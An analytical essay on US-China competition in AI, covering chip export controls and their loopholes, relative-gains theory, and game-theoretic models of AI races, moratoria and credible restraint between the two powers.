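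Nobody outside the two armed forces knows which of them would be quicker to adopt AI. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. But Qi (2026) points out in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Pentagon rules require senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. China aims to have a basically modernised army by 2035. However, Qi also says that both countries have already built AI widely into their weapons and support systems. Ukraine's rapid improvement against jet drones suggests that an army at war can adapt in weeks. Better software for existing equipment will probably spread much faster than new kinds of forces.

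A three-month lead would leave very little time to notice the advantage, plan a war against a nuclear power and win it. The lead in chips looks more useful, because China would need years to build enough factories to close it. That makes chips the natural thing for the United States to withhold.

### What the United States has withheld

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It gave largely military reasons, saying that China used such technology to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and logistics, and improve autonomous systems, as well as to abuse human rights. The restrictions covered chips above a technical threshold, regardless of who in China was buying them. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and the seller cannot tell how it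 will be used.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The department extended the controls to the A800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well. It changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 percent.

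Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under export controls. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence to buy them, wherever the company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Chinese firms may have been able to buy the chips without licences for the previous 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap in the controls.

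The latest change, announced on 16 November 2026, covers chips located outside China. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department said that advances in cloud computing had made this easier, according to Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists five countries that now need licences too: Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Inquisitr expected the rule to take effect after 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe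 Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November.

### Fear, profit or bargaining?

If Powell's mechanism explains the controls, they should depend on how easily China could convert a product into military strength and how usable force seems, rather than on how much China would earn from the trade. The choice of products fits the prediction about convertibility well. At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States tightened its chip rules, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A government that objected to every Chinese gain would not cut tariffs on that scale.

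The rule on rented chips is harder to judge. China could lose access to rented chips on the first day of a war, because the host country could switch them off. But a Chinese company that has trained a model on rented chips can copy it home beforehand. Renting is a military problem if the value lies in the trained model, and much less of one if the army needs thousands of copies running during the fighting.

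Controls meant to protect American commercial advantage would cover a similar list of products, since Chinese companies also need advanced chips to compete with American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025. Whatever his reasons, tighter controls would also leave Anthropic with weaker competitors. Nvidia, however, loses sales under the controls, so American commercial interests do not all favor the same policy.

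The releases of 2025 are hard to explain by fear of the Chinese army. The H20 was no less useful to that army in July than it had been in April, but the bargaining had changed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the release to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. He also said that the United States would keep back its better chips and wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. That reasoning could explain how to sell to a rival without losing the lead, but it fits the later release of the H200 less well.

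The revenue shares make even less sense as protection. They move money from Nvidia, an American company, to the American government. Unless Nvidia raises its prices, they don't change what either country as a whole gains from the sale. A government worried about relative gains would have asked for other terms, such as inspections to keep the chips out of military hands.

Domestic politics seems to have affected the timing of the latest rule. It came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre business in Singapore. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Political Wire, called the rule another sign of the scandal's influence on policy. But it also called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably explains the November timing better than the rule's content.

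The record barely tests the second half of the prediction, about the usability of force. China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first controls, which fits the prediction. But it is hard to find a fall in the danger of war that would explain the releases of 2025. The official reasons for the controls describe what chips would do for Chinese forces and do not estimate what a war would cost either side. As with the Western embargo on the Soviet Union, limited wars or the expense of keeping up could explain why a nuclear power still worries about such gains. I think the evidence supports Powell only to the extent that convertibility helps explain which chips the United States withholds. Bargaining and politics better explain when it releases some of them.

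### Would sharing AI keep the balance steady?

U.S. export controls are meant to preserve a lead over China in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the two countries would do better to reach advanced AI together. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, may as well run. Two runners side by side at the start should agree to cancel the race, because each has a large chance of losing.

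Goldstein and Salib accept that a real AI race has no fixed finish line and that a bigger lead may bring a bigger reward. If an AI that is 5 percent better makes a country 5 percent more likely to win a war, one that is 10 percent better might make it 20 percent more likely. But if rewards grow this way, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and the other side can match them. So here too, rivals who are level have little reason to race, although a country that is already well ahead has a strong one.

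Their advice for late 2026 is unclear because Kimi's three-month gap suggests the two countries are nearly level, while the gap in chips looks more like a clear US lead.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. It would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have a reason to use a new weapon before the other caught up, or to attack for fear of falling behind. The laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, because each government would suspect the other of racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces, as evidence that rival governments can monitor each other, although that arrangement later broke down.

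Equal access may not bring equal strength, however. Suppose a joint laboratory gives A and B 5 units each, instead of the 3 each would have had alone, and they dispute a prize of 30, which they split evenly if there is no war. Each unit A gains adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning a war, but each unit B gains takes only five points off because B's forces adapt more slowly. The laboratory therefore raises A's chance from 0.5 to 0.6, and A attacks if war costs less than 3. B would then get 17 minus the cost of war by joining and 18 by staying out, so it stays out, even though the partners would share the laboratory's gains equally. If war costs more than 3, A does not attack, so B joins and gets 20.

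*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes nearly the opposite view of parity. It expects little real cooperation from China and considers even near-equal capabilities hazardous, because the two countries would compete by lowering their standards on matters such as autonomous weapons and genetic engineering. It therefore argues that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority". The argument concerns who sets the rules rather than who would win a war, but China could not easily tell whether the United States wanted superiority to set standards or to fight. CNAS itself notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived.

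### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to share it or slow it down. Their officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

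In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for these warnings and hold another round of talks in November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

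The two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" at Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dialogue also covers ways of testing advanced models before release, but it contains no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Two days before the summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

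These agreements are weak evidence on whether relative gains matter. A warning about a dangerous model protects both countries and makes neither army much stronger, so Powell, Grieco and Keohane would all expect governments to accept it. The promise about military decisions also barely constrains either government, since neither can check the other's compliance from outside and an officer who approves whatever the software recommends would arguably satisfy it. Trump's reluctance is better evidence, because stronger guardrails might have reduced the American lead, though "leadership" could mean profits or prestige as easily as military power.

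Even safety talks can carry a small relative gain. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who value the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably sees that it could learn the same things about the United States. A government that has lost control of a model may hesitate to tell its rival exactly what went wrong.

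Qi suggests a channel for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading, with the question of blame left for later. This narrow purpose would limit what each side has to reveal. Qi regards the competition for military advantage in AI as zero-sum and doubts that recognising common risks is enough to overcome mutual suspicion.

### A race that could destroy both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that a common risk could produce an agreement. They study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. Critics say each country would have an incentive to break a moratorium whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when this is true. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such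 a ban.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a loss of C. A winner that paused has no such accident, while a winner that raced has one 15 percent of the time. Racing against a state that has paused improves a state's chance of winning. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

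C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

In this formula, s is the chance that a state that races and wins avoids an accident, set at 0.85. P is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B measures the benefit of racing while the other pauses. B is larger when states are more certain what it takes to build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the point at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two evenly matched states and a B of 1.5, one of the paper's cases, the formulas give the following results.

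| Winner's advantage (W) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | when C is above 1.6 | when C is above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | when C is above 0.8 | when C is above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | always | when C is above 2.0 |

In the top row, both states race if they think an accident would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, each will pause if it expects the other to, so diplomacy could lead both to pause.

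On these assumptions, a large lead makes agreement harder, and the country that is behind would be the more difficult one to persuade. A state with a 95 percent chance of winning pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The weaker state then races unless C is above about 3.9, since racing is its only real hope of overtaking the leader.

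Pausing is also milder in the model than in most proposals. Even when both states pause, one still eventually wins and gets the winner's advantage. The moratorium makes the race safer but doesn't cancel it, so it doesn't protect the loser from the winner as Goldstein and Salib's cancelled race would.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear an accident, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. Most of this evidence shows concern among experts and the American public. A government can share that concern and still give priority to its lead, as Trump's remarks in September suggest.

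In the model, no state decides whether to fight, and war has no cost. The model does include convertibility, because W reflects how quickly winning brings a military advantage. In Powell's terms, W should also depend on whether the winner could profitably use that advantage. If nuclear retaliation made war too costly, the winner might keep its commercial lead but would find it harder to subordinate the loser. W might then be closer to 0.3 than to 1, and a pause would be much easier to agree on.

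### An accident is not a cost of war

C and the cost of war can both make states more willing to sign an agreement, but they work differently. Adding an accident to the original worked example shows how. Suppose that without a deal, the two states develop AI carelessly and each can expect to lose 3 units from an accident. The deal removes that danger but still gives A its relative gain of 2.

| Expected loss from an accident without a deal | Cost of war (c) | B's total if it refuses | B's total if it signs | B's choice | What A does afterwards |
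|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 6 | refuses | keeps the peace |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | signs | attacks |
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 9 | signs | keeps the peace |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | signs | keeps the peace |

In the second row, B fears an accident enough to sign a deal that leads to an attack. B is right to sign, because the accident would be worse, but A's relative gain is still dangerous. Only a higher cost of war removes A's reason to use its advantage. B would have good reason to press for a more equal deal in the second row, but no military reason to do so in the last two.

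Two governments negotiating a treaty to slow AI down might both be terrified of losing control of a superintelligence and still argue over whether a pause would freeze one side's lead. The shared danger gives them a reason to settle the argument, and if it is large enough they may accept quite unequal terms. But the danger gives the weaker side no assurance about what happens once it has passed.

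### Could the leader bind itself?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive advantage in AI to threaten other states' survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believes it is might start a preventive war.

In their model the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. If the rival attacks early, each side loses c. If the rival waits and the United States tramples it, the rival loses V, which is larger than c. An aggressive United States would gain D from trampling its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

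A public promise can reassure the rival if breaking it would cost the United States at least D. Spending money up front to prove good intentions does not work. An aggressive government would happily pay as well, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an early war. And if a restrained government might later turn aggressive, with probability p, the rival waits only if

p ≤ c / V

If the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks once it thinks the other state is more than 10 percent likely to change its mind.

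The cost of war therefore restrains the weaker state in this model, whereas in Powell's it restrains the stronger one. Patell and Guest treat a decisive advantage as one that a state can use with almost no risk. If D were 20 but the United States would still lose 15 to retaliation for trampling the rival, a promise that cost 5 to break would be enough. If it would lose more than 20 to retaliation, the rival would need no promise.

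A rival's uncertainty also makes preventive war less attractive. A rival might see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy its enemies. The combined chance is 5 percent, half of what would justify a preventive war in the example above. Patell and Guest therefore think that modest measures could be worthwhile, even though none would satisfy a rival that was certain it would be destroyed.

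Some of their measures are ordinary politics, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike. Even these need careful drafting, because one past bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A sudden attack by machines might meet neither condition.

Their boldest proposals, such as leaving AI facilities vulnerable, which Mueller discusses, would give other countries a way to punish a broken promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States would then be choosing the kind of dependence on foreign data centres that it now tries to deny to China through the November rule.

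Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. The penalty might also look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich, and a country strong enough to overwhelm its rival might take the chips back. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would need to recover them at the same time as it struck its rival.
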